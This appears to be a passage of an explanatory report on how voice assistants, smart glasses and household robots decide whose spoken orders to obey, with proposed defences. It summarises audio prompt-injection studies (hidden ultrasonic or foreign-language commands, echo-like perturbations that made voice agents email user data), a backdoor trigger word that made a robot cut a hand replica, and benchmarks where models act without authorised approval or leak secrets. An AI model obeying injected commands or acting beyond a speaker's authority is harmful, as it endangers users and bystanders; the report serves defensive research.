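Making both partners administrators would reduce the imbalance, and 89.7% of participants in He's study would always give a spouse administrative access. But sharing access would not solve the problem if either administrator could remove the other. Zeng and Roesner leave open how to design a system that resists an abusive administrator.

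### Guests, carers and disabled residents

Enrolling is a burden for a short-term visitor. Each person needs a Google Account to use Voice Match, and a member of the household needs an iPhone or iPad to make personal requests on a HomePod. A babysitter who comes once a month may not want to give a voice sample to the company that makes the family's device. A care agency may send a different person every week, and the resident would have to enrol each one.

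Strict checks could be hardest on a disabled resident who relies on voice control. Someone who cannot easily reach a switch may also be unable to pick up a phone to approve a request. If fatigue or illness changes their speech, the device may reject them even though they have no other way to operate it. A spoken code is hard to keep secret for someone who is rarely alone, since every carer in the room hears it.

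Zeng and Roesner suggest letting anyone nearby use basic functions without signing in, as with an ordinary light switch. The survey supports this for lights, and He and colleagues would also let babysitters adjust the temperature. A smart speaker would still need to distinguish a person in the room from a television or a voice at the window.

The front door is harder, because a resident who cannot get up may need voice unlocking more than anyone else. The safest arrangement may be to grant access from a phone instead of through the speaker. Some locks already let an owner give a visitor temporary access this way, so a carer could come in without the resident saying a code aloud.

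## Language-model assistants and devices that listen all day

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home are voice assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, and often sound, to give a suitable reply to almost anything. The original Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of types, such as Weather, and could do little with a request that fitted none of them. A language model can interpret open-ended requests, and it can respond to a single sentence by calling several tools, which are functions for tasks such as setting a timer, sending a message or changing the heating.

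A language model should in some ways make an assistant harder to set off by mistake, since it should be better at telling a request from a remark like "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". But a sentence that does set it off can also do more. If a character in a television drama says, "We're going away, get the house ready," the original Alexa would probably have found no matching command, but a language model might turn down the heating, switch off the lamps and start the vacuum cleaner.

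### One wake word, many requests

Alexa+ customers have to say "Alexa" only once, and the assistant then follows the conversation, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant*. Amazon turns on this feature, called Follow Up Mode, on compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+. Google's Continued Conversation does much the same for Gemini for Home. For the rest of the conversation, neither assistant has the wake word as evidence that a person is speaking to it.

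An indicator shows when Alexa+ will accept speech without the wake word, according to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*. On some Echo Show devices, which have screens, people can also interrupt Alexa by facing the screen in view of the camera. Amazon had earlier tried a similar feature, Conversation Mode, on the Echo Show 10, which answered anyone in the room who looked at the camera while speaking, according to TechRadar's *What is Alexa Conversation Mode and how does it work?* Someone who faces the screen is probably talking to it, so this check would normally exclude a voice from a television across the room, but a child or a guest would pass it as easily as the owner. People had to ask for Conversation Mode each time they wanted it, whereas Follow Up Mode is on by default.

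Memory is the other large change. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* says the assistant can remember details of earlier conversations "when specifically asked". Amazon's FAQs go further and say that a customer who merely mentions liking Thai food may later get restaurant recommendations that reflect it. Alexa+ may also share relevant details with skills. In Amazon's example, a music skill making a holiday playlist receives information from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches.

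If the assistant stores a guest's remark as the owner's, the remark could affect what it tells the owner weeks later. *Voice Agents* (2026) warns that context can leak from one speaker to another on a shared device unless its designers deliberately keep each speaker's context separate.

### What reaches the model

A language model can tell the owner from the television only if the rest of the system gives it information that distinguishes them. *Voices as Handles* (2026) describes the simplest design, in which speech recognition turns each remark into text and the model receives only the transcript. The transcript omits the sound of the voice, its loudness and the direction it came from, so a command from a film looks identical to the same command from the owner.

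*Voices as Handles* proposes adding a marker, made from the speaker embedding, before each remark so that the model can match remarks from the same person. The marker doesn't name the speaker, so the device would still have to link it to a member of the household and look up what that person may do.

Newer models take in the sound itself. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of this design: some models convert sound into units that they process like words, others convert it into continuous measurements, and a few combine the two. All three can preserve some information about the voice and the room, so a model could in principle detect that a command came from a loudspeaker or a stranger. However, *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) cites recent studies that found a substantial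 gap between understanding what someone said and identifying who said it.

### Missing the second voice

An assistant can mistake two people for one person who has changed their mind. In an example from *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), one person asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and another says, "No, let's just get the usual." The researchers tested five audio models on 2,000 synthetic recordings in which a second speaker interrupts a request. The models were supposed to use the interruption if it helped the first speaker, such as by correcting an error, and otherwise ignore it. They did this in 19 to 24% of cases.

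The researchers chose that policy themselves and did not tell the models to follow it, so a model could score low even if it noticed the second voice. Better evidence comes from another test, in which the researchers re-recorded some of the exchanges with one voice speaking all the words and compared each model's answers to the two versions. ChatGPT-4o-audio and Kimi-Audio gave almost the same answer whether one person had spoken or two, scoring 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The other three models scored between 0.39 and 0.71, although a model that varies its wording anyway would also score lower.

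Lee and colleagues found that telling the model Qwen2.5-Omni that several people were in the room, and whether to use or ignore the second speaker, raised its score only from 24 to 37%. Much of that gain came from the model ignoring the second speaker whether or not it should have. Training the same model on about 88,000 examples raised the score to 83%, and from 17 to 60% on 100 recordings of real people.

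The training examples also mattered. A version trained without single-voice copies of the interruptions learned to guess from the wording, and it wrongly detected a second speaker in 67% of single-voice recordings. Adding the copies reduced this to 16%. So a model can learn to use the sound of a voice, but it may not if the wording is an easier clue.

### A room with several speakers

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who quietly asks the kitchen assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter. Minutes later, the daughter asks what is in the parcel. Alexa+ gave away similar information when it told Amanda Caswell's son what she had ordered, although she had not asked it to keep her orders secret.

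The researchers built 1,152 such scenes, half in English and half in Mandarin, each with two or three speakers. In one type, someone asks for an action that another person controls. The model has to carry it out if that person has approved it, refuse if they have rejected it, and check with them if they have not decided. In another type, the model has to withhold a fact from one listener. The researchers also stopped some conversations before anyone had spoken to the model, so the correct response was silence. The table gives results for five of the 12 models on the English scenes.

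| Model | Handled authority correctly | Withheld the fact correctly | Spoke before anyone addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2.1, extra-high reasoning | 86.5% | 82.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 85.4% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 63.5% | 57.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 4-12B | 42.7% | 38.5% | 85.9% |

Even the best model mishandled about one in seven of the requests that depended on somebody's authority. In some of those cases, the model may have refused an action that the right person had approved, which is safer but still annoying. The speech was synthetic and scripted. The first two columns are based on 96 scenes each, so small differences between models mean little.

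Xiong and colleagues investigated why models failed by replacing the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. Gemma's scores on authority and secrecy rose to about 85%, so its main problem had been working out who said what. The two Gemini models gained at most 10.4 percentage points and still failed in 10 to 22% of scenes. Perfect speaker recognition would not have prevented those failures, since the transcript already labelled every speaker correctly.

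In some scenes, the person in charge had never given an opinion. Models with downloadable weights went ahead without that person's approval in 28.6% of these scenes when they received audio and 33.3% when they received a transcript.

Models also differ in how often they report that they missed something, which matters because an assistant that fills in a partly heard remark may act on something nobody said. When important background speech was much quieter than the main conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered it in 15.6% of cases, about the same as human listeners. But it flagged only 6.2% of its misses, compared with roughly half for GPT Realtime 2.1 at its medium setting.

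*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can listen and speak at the same time. In one task, the model had to stay silent during speech that was irrelevant to it, then leave that speech out of its next reply.

| Model | Stayed silent | Left the speech out of its reply, if it had stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 98.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5% | 73.8% |
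| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5% | 79.9% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed both parts in about 69% of cases, and Grok Voice in about 74%. A user would notice an assistant talking over a conversation, but might miss that a stranger's remark had changed its answer.

GPT-Realtime-2.1 looks more restrained here than in the *MSI-Bench* results, probably because the tests differ. Dong and colleagues measured silence before the user had finished their turn, whereas Xiong and colleagues ended the recording after a remark to another person, and that pause may have prompted the model to reply. Some of the silence may also reflect a general slowness to speak, since the four models in the table began their own replies at the right time in only 28 to 41% of cases.

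### Commands from a third party

The people in these experiments meant no harm when they interrupted, but an attacker can place a command in the sound that a model receives. Researchers call this audio prompt injection. Similarly, a language model may follow an instruction hidden in a web page or email as if the user had written it.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by pairing a typed question with a recording that contained a different spoken instruction. The most and least resistant models differed by more than 90 percentage points in how often they kept to the user's question. GPT-4o-audio was among the least resistant, although it resisted another attack, which used biased background speech, almost perfectly. Models better at following instructions tended to be easier to mislead. Five models are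 too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, because a model that readily follows instructions may also follow those of someone other than the user.

A more realistic attack mixes the command with the user's own request. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models with simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk. The attacks used ten ways of making the command hard for people to notice or understand, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion and a foreign language. On average, the models followed the attacker's command 49% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time.

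Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack. It may have resisted the attacks partly because it was bad at following instructions from anyone. The attacks also reduced the share of users' own requests that the 11 models completed, from 76% to 25%.

Commands disguised by using a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 6% for whispered ones. These figures come from digitally mixed sound, and another language model judged the results. Liu and colleagues also ran smaller tests through the air and on a commercial phone with volunteers, and some attacks still worked. The study does not show that criminals have used these attacks.

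Their defence separates the voices in a recording, compares them and blocks the request if a second voice seems to be giving a command. It needs no voice profile. It cut the average success rate of the ten attack methods from 49% to about 14%. It wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of genuine requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. A family dinner would probably sound more like the meeting than the park. The researchers expect the defence to be less reliable if the attacker uses a recording or a good clone of the user's voice.

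An attacker can steer a model from outside the room by tampering with a recording that the user asks it about. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered recordings in ways that sounded like natural echo to a listener but pushed the model towards a chosen response. Across 13 models, the attack's average success rate on unfamiliar user requests was 79 to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour.

The method requires access to a model's internal weights, which many developers publish. It also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. Chen and colleagues got these agents to run searches, download files and email a user's information, and reported the problem to both companies. Such a recording could reach an assistant when a user asks it to summarize an online video or a meeting.

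### "Hey Meta, start Live AI"

The best-known failure of a wearable assistant involved no attacker. It happened on September 17, 2025, when Meta showed its new smart glasses at its Connect event in Menlo Park, California, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg’s AI glasses live demo fails spectacularly at major tech event*. One demonstration featured Live AI, which gives Meta's assistant a continuous view through the glasses' camera and lets the wearer talk to it without repeating "Hey Meta."

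UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* gives the fullest account. Jack Mancuso, a chef with a large online following, stood in a kitchen on Meta's campus and said, "Hey Meta, start Live AI." The assistant complimented him on his ingredients. When he asked how to start making a Korean-inspired steak sauce, it told him he had already combined the base ingredients, although the bowl in front of him was empty, according to TweakTown. He asked again, got the same answer and handed back to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who blamed the Wi-Fi (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*).

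Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. He said the venue's loudspeakers had carried Mancuso's words, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but TechRadar quotes him as saying it "had done it for everyone in that building", and the extra traffic overloaded the server. Bosworth called this a failure of the demonstration, not of the product.

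Meta itself confirmed what had happened, as the manufacturer did with the British cat food order. Jake Steineman, who works with developers at Meta, also explained the failure publicly, according to Road to VR's *Why Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Failed on Stage at Connect*. Neither account gives the number of glasses. Bosworth also did not explain why an overloaded server would cause the assistant to keep answering that the ingredients were already mixed. UploadVR suggests that the assistant may have repeated answers saved from a rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration, but offers no proof of either.

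Bosworth's distinction applies to the server, since customers at home would not all have been using a development machine, but not to the activation. The glasses responded to a voice that was not their wearers' and came from a loudspeaker, as an Echo did in 2017. Live AI also starts a continuous feed from a camera on the wearer's face, which could have more serious consequences than an unwanted weather report.

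UploadVR argues that voice authentication would have prevented the problem, and notes that Meta's assistant did not have it at the time. Authentication would certainly have helped, but if it had accepted other people's voices at the 3.2% rate of Apple's 2018 system, about 16 of every 500 pairs of glasses would still have started.

### Glasses and the people around them

Glasses have an advantage over a kitchen speaker because the wearer's mouth is always in nearly the same place relative to the microphones. A voice from a loudspeaker or a person across the table reaches each microphone with different timing and loudness than the wearer's voice does. The Meta study *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. It collected 3,842 recordings from glasses in offices, cafés, cars, parks and streets. In one task, a model had to carry out requests meant for the assistant and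 ignore side talk (speech meant for someone else).

A model that received one channel of sound was right 85.6% of the time on this task, compared with 93.9% for a model that received several. If errors were equally common for requests and side talk, and someone's glasses picked up 500 irrelevant remarks a day, the first model would wrongly accept about 72 of them and the second about 30, which is still a lot for a device that can send messages.

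Recognizing the wearer's voice would not fully solve the problem either, because the wearer also engages in side talk. "Send it to Anna" may be a request to the glasses or to a colleague. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also describe side talk as a significant challenge in *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses*. Their system combines sound focused on the wearer, selection of the best microphone and a separate side-talk detector.

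A pendant swinging on a cord or a companion device on a café table would have a less predictable position relative to its owner's mouth. If it had no screen, it would have to ask for confirmation aloud or through a phone. A spoken question such as "Shall I message your doctor?" would reveal the owner's business to everyone at the table.

All of these are ambient devices, which listen or watch for long periods and may act without being addressed each time. Someone who wears one all day passes colleagues, shop assistants and other people's children, none of whom agreed to be users. The device may record or repeat what these people say, and it may obey their stray commands, so both they and the owner need protection. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security research, describes how to train audio models to suppress responses about bystanders while still understanding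 the intended speaker. It adds that filtering out background speech does not show who the remaining speaker is or whether that person is allowed to order an action.

### "Remind her to take her pills"

One proposed rule for such devices, drawn from defences against prompt injection, is to treat overheard speech as information and not as an instruction. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* uses the term instruction provenance for controls on which content may guide a system's behaviour. For example, an assistant reading an email aloud should report a payment request in the email without making the payment. The rule is harder to apply to speech because a device has to work out who spoke in a room and to whom, whereas an email comes with a sender's address.

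An ambient device in the kitchen of Ruth, who is 84, might hear a visitor at the door tell her son, "Remind her to take her pills." It should not set a reminder, because the request is for her son, even though the wording alone suggests that the device should obey.

If the visitor is facing the device, the sentence is a request to it, but the visitor has no authority over Ruth's medicines. The device can still ask Ruth whether she would like a reminder, and if she says yes, the instruction is hers. It should also ask which pills and when, since a reminder at the wrong time might lead her to take a second dose. These questions take a few seconds and might prevent a dose being missed because the device ignored the visitor.

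If the visitor is a nurse whom Ruth has authorised to manage her reminders, the device should act on the nurse's requests about them once it has good evidence of who is speaking. If Ruth has dementia, her own "yes" may be less reliable than the nurse's request, so the household would need to decide in advance whose confirmation counts.

Memory makes the rule harder to keep. *Voice Agents* treats storing a preference, retrieving it and acting on it as three separate decisions. A device that sets no reminder might still store that Ruth takes pills, then mention it to the next guest who asks how she is. Dong and colleagues found that models that had correctly stayed silent often used the irrelevant speech in their next reply, which suggests that this is a practical concern. The device would need to store the source of a remark along with its content, and limit who can hear it later.

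In an emergency, Ruth could die if the device waited for her permission, and the rule does not require it to wait. If the visitor shouts, "Call an ambulance, she's fallen," the shout is strong evidence that Ruth needs help, and she would almost certainly want the device to call. But if a device may act on any information that seems important enough, a hospital drama could also make it call an ambulance. The device would need some further evidence, such as an answer to a spoken question or the sound of a fall, but less of it when delay is dangerous.

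A language model that applies the rule can still make mistakes or follow a hidden command. *Voice Agents* therefore recommends separating the component that decides from the one that acts, and passing information about the speaker's identity and the limits of their authority between them. *From Intent to Action* (2026) studies the decision for cars. The model chooses a response based on the transcript, information about the speaker and source, the state of the vehicle and a list of available tools. Unlocking the doors may be acceptable when the car is parked but not at motorway speed, and a request from an unauthenticated speaker may need confirmation. In Ruth's kitchen, the reminder software could run a similar check itself and reject a request labelled as a visitor's until Ruth confirmed it, even if the model had already decided to obey.

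## Household robots that take spoken orders

A household robot can carry out an order with its own hands, whereas a smart speaker needs a connected lamp or lock. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a human-shaped robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that deliveries would start in 2026. In early November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as upcoming.

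Other makers are also still testing their robots. Figure, a Californian company, had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus robot to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, wants a robot that can handle about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar home from spoken or written instructions alone. He estimates that this is two to ten years away, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026).

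### What makers say about voices

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, expects people to control humanoids mainly by speech. Figure, Tesla, 1X and Agility Robotics have shown robots that follow spoken requests, according to Oitzman's *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (2025). Figure invites customers to "Talk, ask, or delegate". 1X's product page, *NEO*, advertises voice control of "all features" and gives "Get the door" as an example.

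1X also says NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it, which is the address check. The company's launch statement does not explain whether NEO can tell residents apart by voice or face, or whether it takes orders from guests. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website and its dealings with customers, and mentions neither voice profiles nor faces. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the robot to personal, domestic use but set no rules about who may command it. 1X may set such rules in the app or in the terms of sale, which buyers see only when they pay.

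TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as saying that it does not use data from household tasks "to build a profile of you". That answer is about training data, so NEO might still store a voice profile to recognise its owner.

A home robot can recognise people. Sony's robot dog Aibo remembered family faces in 2019, although TechRadar notes that Sony could not sell it in Illinois because of the state's biometric data law. Researchers at UC3M, a university in Madrid, have developed software that lets a robot learn to recognise the members of a household by voice. When a voice matches no existing profile and the person keeps talking, the software creates a new one.

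Creating profiles through conversation removes the burden of enrolment, but a profile should not give anyone authority, because a burglar who chats to the robot for long enough would also get one. The profile would only let the robot recognise someone it had met before, so somebody in charge would still have to give each new profile its permissions.

### Who can let an operator in

For chores that NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to control the robot through a virtual reality headset. This may happen often at first. According to Fortune (2026), NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

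A human operator takes over the robot only when the owner requests it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The owner schedules the work in an app and can end it at any time. The robot's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take control. Owners can also mark rooms as off limits to the robot and have it blur people's faces.

Whoever controls the app therefore seems to have authority over remote operation. 1X does not explain whether "all features" includes remote operation. If it does, a spoken order might also start a session. A visitor may not know what the robot's blue ears mean, and has not agreed to let a stranger watch.

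Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere, using the app and a headset. A daughter could use this to check on her father after a fall. But an abusive partner who moves out and keeps the password could walk the robot through the victim's home, which is far more intrusive than changing the heating remotely.

### What a body changes

A robot built on a language model turns a request into a series of steps. In an example from DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026), someone asks a robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it. The robot's plan includes finding the apple, putting it on the board, grabbing a knife and cutting the apple.

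A household robot's permissions have to apply to each step of its plan as well as to the request. If a six-year-old asks for a fruit salad, the request contains nothing dangerous, but the plan includes using a knife. A robot that checked only the request would pick up the knife in front of the child.

Some limits protect people no matter who is speaking. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. NEO also has a soft body and covered joints that should not pinch fingers. Such limits are more dependable than a voice check because the robot doesn't have to identify anyone, but they also rule out useful work, such as most cooking.

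NEO weighs 30 kg and walks at 1.4 metres a second. If it needs one second to recognise the word "stop", it will walk another 1.4 metres, enough to reach a toddler on the other side of a narrow kitchen. At their top speed of 8 metres a second, its hands would travel 80 cm in a tenth of a second, before anyone could finish the word. 1X may well keep the robot slower than this near people, but a spoken "stop" is still too slow to be the main protection against a collision, so the robot has to detect people and stop by itself.

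In Qiao's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (2025), the researcher Xu Zikai says that an out-of-control robot injured the foot of someone at his company, and that a four-legged robot slammed into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. Both cases rest on his account, which doesn't mention a spoken order.

### "Get the door"

1X says that NEO will open doors for guests from its first day in a home. An August lock requires a spoken PIN when someone asks Alexa or Google to open it, but a robot that can turn the latch from the inside could open the door without the PIN, as any resident can.

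Someone outside who shouts "Get the door" passes the address and liveness checks, so only the identity and permission checks would stop the robot from opening it.

An order can be risky even when it comes from the owner. Suppose she is upstairs, hears the bell and calls out "Get the door", expecting her sister. She has every right to give the order, but she doesn't know who is outside. The robot could look first and tell her that it sees two men she has not introduced to it. That would take a few seconds, and a smart speaker without a camera could not do it.

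The robot may also control other devices in the house. Koetsier describes a video in which somebody asks a spare NEO head, resting on some books, to pick a film, and it turns on the television and plays *The Lord of the Rings*. 1X employees already use such heads to control devices throughout their homes, so a robot may need rules for making purchases and setting thermostats as well as for what it does with its hands.

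### Looking at the speaker

A robot has better evidence than a smart speaker about who is talking. NEO has four microphones that can together focus on sound from one direction, and two cameras that can estimate distance. A robot with this equipment could work out where a voice came from, look there and check whether someone's lips were moving. It could also detect whether that person was facing it or talking to somebody else.

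This should help the robot ignore orders from a television, because a face on a screen is flat and stays inside a frame. It should also defeat many cloned voices, since a voice played from a phone has no moving lips to go with it. 1X says that NEO uses what it sees in conversation and responds to gestures, but the company has not published a test of whether the robot uses its cameras to decide whose orders to follow.

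Face and voice checks can fail together. A teenager who passes for his older brother in one voice check out of ten and one face check out of ten would pass both once in a hundred attempts if the errors were independent. But brothers who sound alike often look alike too, so the real figure would probably be higher.

A household robot can't see who is speaking when the person calls from another room, stands behind it or lies in a dark bedroom. Unlike a smart speaker, it can go and look. That would waste time for a harmless request, such as putting away the dishes, but would be reasonable before opening the front door.

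### The Unitree takeover

Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy showed a reporter from the Chinese news service Yicai how he could take over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

Qiao's description of a remote takeover does not mention speech. A hacker first gains control from a distance, then bypasses the official controller and operates the motors directly. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* briefly summarizes another outlet's report on demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, where attackers gained full control of robots "through voice commands or wireless links". One hijacked robot then used short-range wireless signals to infect another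 that was offline.

OODA Loop probably describes the same team's work, though it names neither Darknavy nor Unitree. Its headline attributes the takeover to a single voice command, but the article also mentions a possible wireless route. Yicai's account is good evidence that Darknavy could take over a Unitree humanoid and make it act violently, but the evidence that speech alone was enough is much weaker. Both accounts describe demonstrations by security researchers, not attacks on an owner.

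Even if speech did give access, the robot's failure was different from obeying a stranger. An order to open the door is fine coming from the owner, so a robot that obeys the same order from a stranger needs a permission check. But nobody, including the owner, should be able to take control of the motors by speaking a sentence that exploits a software flaw, so the maker has to repair the software. Speaker recognition might reduce the number of people who can reach such a flaw, but it would not help if the flaw were in software that processes the sound before the speaker is checked.

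Attackers can exploit other flaws without speech. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes one that they could reach over Bluetooth, in an attack that could spread from robot to robot. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes.

In 2026, researchers at Binghamton University in New York planted a hidden trigger word in a language model and made a fruit-slicing robot cut a replica of a human hand. The attacker has to tamper with the language model beforehand. Identifying the speaker would not prevent the attack, because the owner could set it off by saying the word.

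### Easy to stop, harder to start

One rule for robots is that anyone may stop them, but only certain people may start a risky action. The reason is that the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Let B be the benefit of obeying a proper order, H the harm of obeying an improper one, and p the probability that the order is proper. Obeying is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which gives:

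p > H / (H + B)

Suppose that wrongly opening the front door would do 99 times as much harm as rightly opening it would do good. The robot should then open the door only if it is more than 99% sure that it should. It needs much less certainty to obey "stop", because pausing does little harm and may save someone's hand. If the benefit of a necessary stop is 99 times the harm of an unnecessary one, the robot should stop even when there is only a 2% chance that somebody needs it to.

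A household might apply the rule like this:

| Order | Who could give it | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" or "Move away from me" | Anyone | None |
| "Bring me some water" | Anyone in the home | None |
| "Open the front door" | Residents chosen by the owner | Look at who is outside |
| "Let an operator take over" | Owner | Approval on the owner's phone |
| "Cut up the apple" | Nobody, until the robot can use a knife safely | Not applicable |

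"Move away from me" belongs in the first row because people should not need permission to keep a machine off their bodies. A guest may have no say over the kitchen, but can still refuse to let the robot touch them.

Factories already follow the first half of the rule, since an emergency stop button works for whoever presses it. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the stop overrides the machine's other functions, and the machine cannot start again until someone deliberately resets it. Another standard, ISO 13482, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile ones that do household tasks. A spoken stop command would be a useful addition to a button but should not replace it, because a microphone may miss a word when the vacuum cleaner is on.

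In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, showed how a robot could refuse an order. They programmed a small humanoid to check several conditions before obeying, including whether the speaker had the authority to give the order. The robot refused to turn off its obstacle detection for a person who was not authorised. The researchers did not measure how often it would identify the right person in a busy home.

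### When two people disagree

If one parent tells the robot to throw out a pile of papers and the other says "No, leave them", both may have full authority. Giving priority to "stop" settles what the robot should do for now, since it can throw the papers out later but may not be able to get them back. It can wait and ask the parents to agree.

The same priority gives everyone a veto. A teenager could stop the robot every day when it starts clearing his room, and his parents would never get it cleaned. The robot therefore needs a way to resume. It might pause for anyone but let a parent overrule the teenager once it has checked that nobody is in danger.

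Even the best audio model that Xiong and colleagues tested mishandled about one in seven requests that depended on somebody's authority. That would be a poor record for a robot at the front door, so a separate program should check risky steps before the robot carries them out.

### A prankster, a child and a guest

Suppose Ruth, from the earlier example about pills, has a carer robot, and her grandson likes to shout "stop" at it as a joke. If he does it 12 times in an hour and the robot pauses for 30 seconds each time, Ruth loses six minutes of help. But if the robot follows the factory rule and waits for an authorised person to reset it, one shout while Ruth is asleep could delay her lunch until her daughter comes home from work.

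For low-risk jobs, the robot could look around and then carry on by itself. It could also tell Ruth's daughter about the repeated stops. It should not learn to ignore the boy, because his thirteenth shout may come when his fingers are in a closing drawer.

The robot must also stop in a way that keeps people safe. If it is helping Ruth out of a chair, it should hold still and keep supporting her. If it let go, she would fall, and cutting the power could make a two-legged robot fall on her. Fortune notes that NEO sometimes falls over even in normal use.

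A toddler in danger may scream or push instead of saying "stop", and the robot should treat either as a stop. But suppose a seven-year-old shouts, "Get my sister out of the bath!" The child has no authority to make a robot lift a baby. Lifting her badly could injure her, but doing nothing could be fatal.

Anyone should be able to send the robot for help. It could go to the bathroom, call loudly for a parent and phone for an ambulance without touching the baby. If no adult came and her face was under water, the benefit of lifting her would outweigh almost any risk from a clumsy grip. Even so, parents should not rely on a robot to lift her when it finishes just over half of its tidying tasks.

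A guest who collapses alone in the hall may need the robot to open the front door to an ambulance crew. The table above gives guests no authority to order that. The robot could call the owner, who could check its cameras and approve the request remotely. If the owner did not answer, a rule agreed in advance could let the robot open the door in a medical emergency. The robot should phone the ambulance service itself and keep the door closed until the crew arrives, because a burglar might fake a collapse to let in an accomplice.
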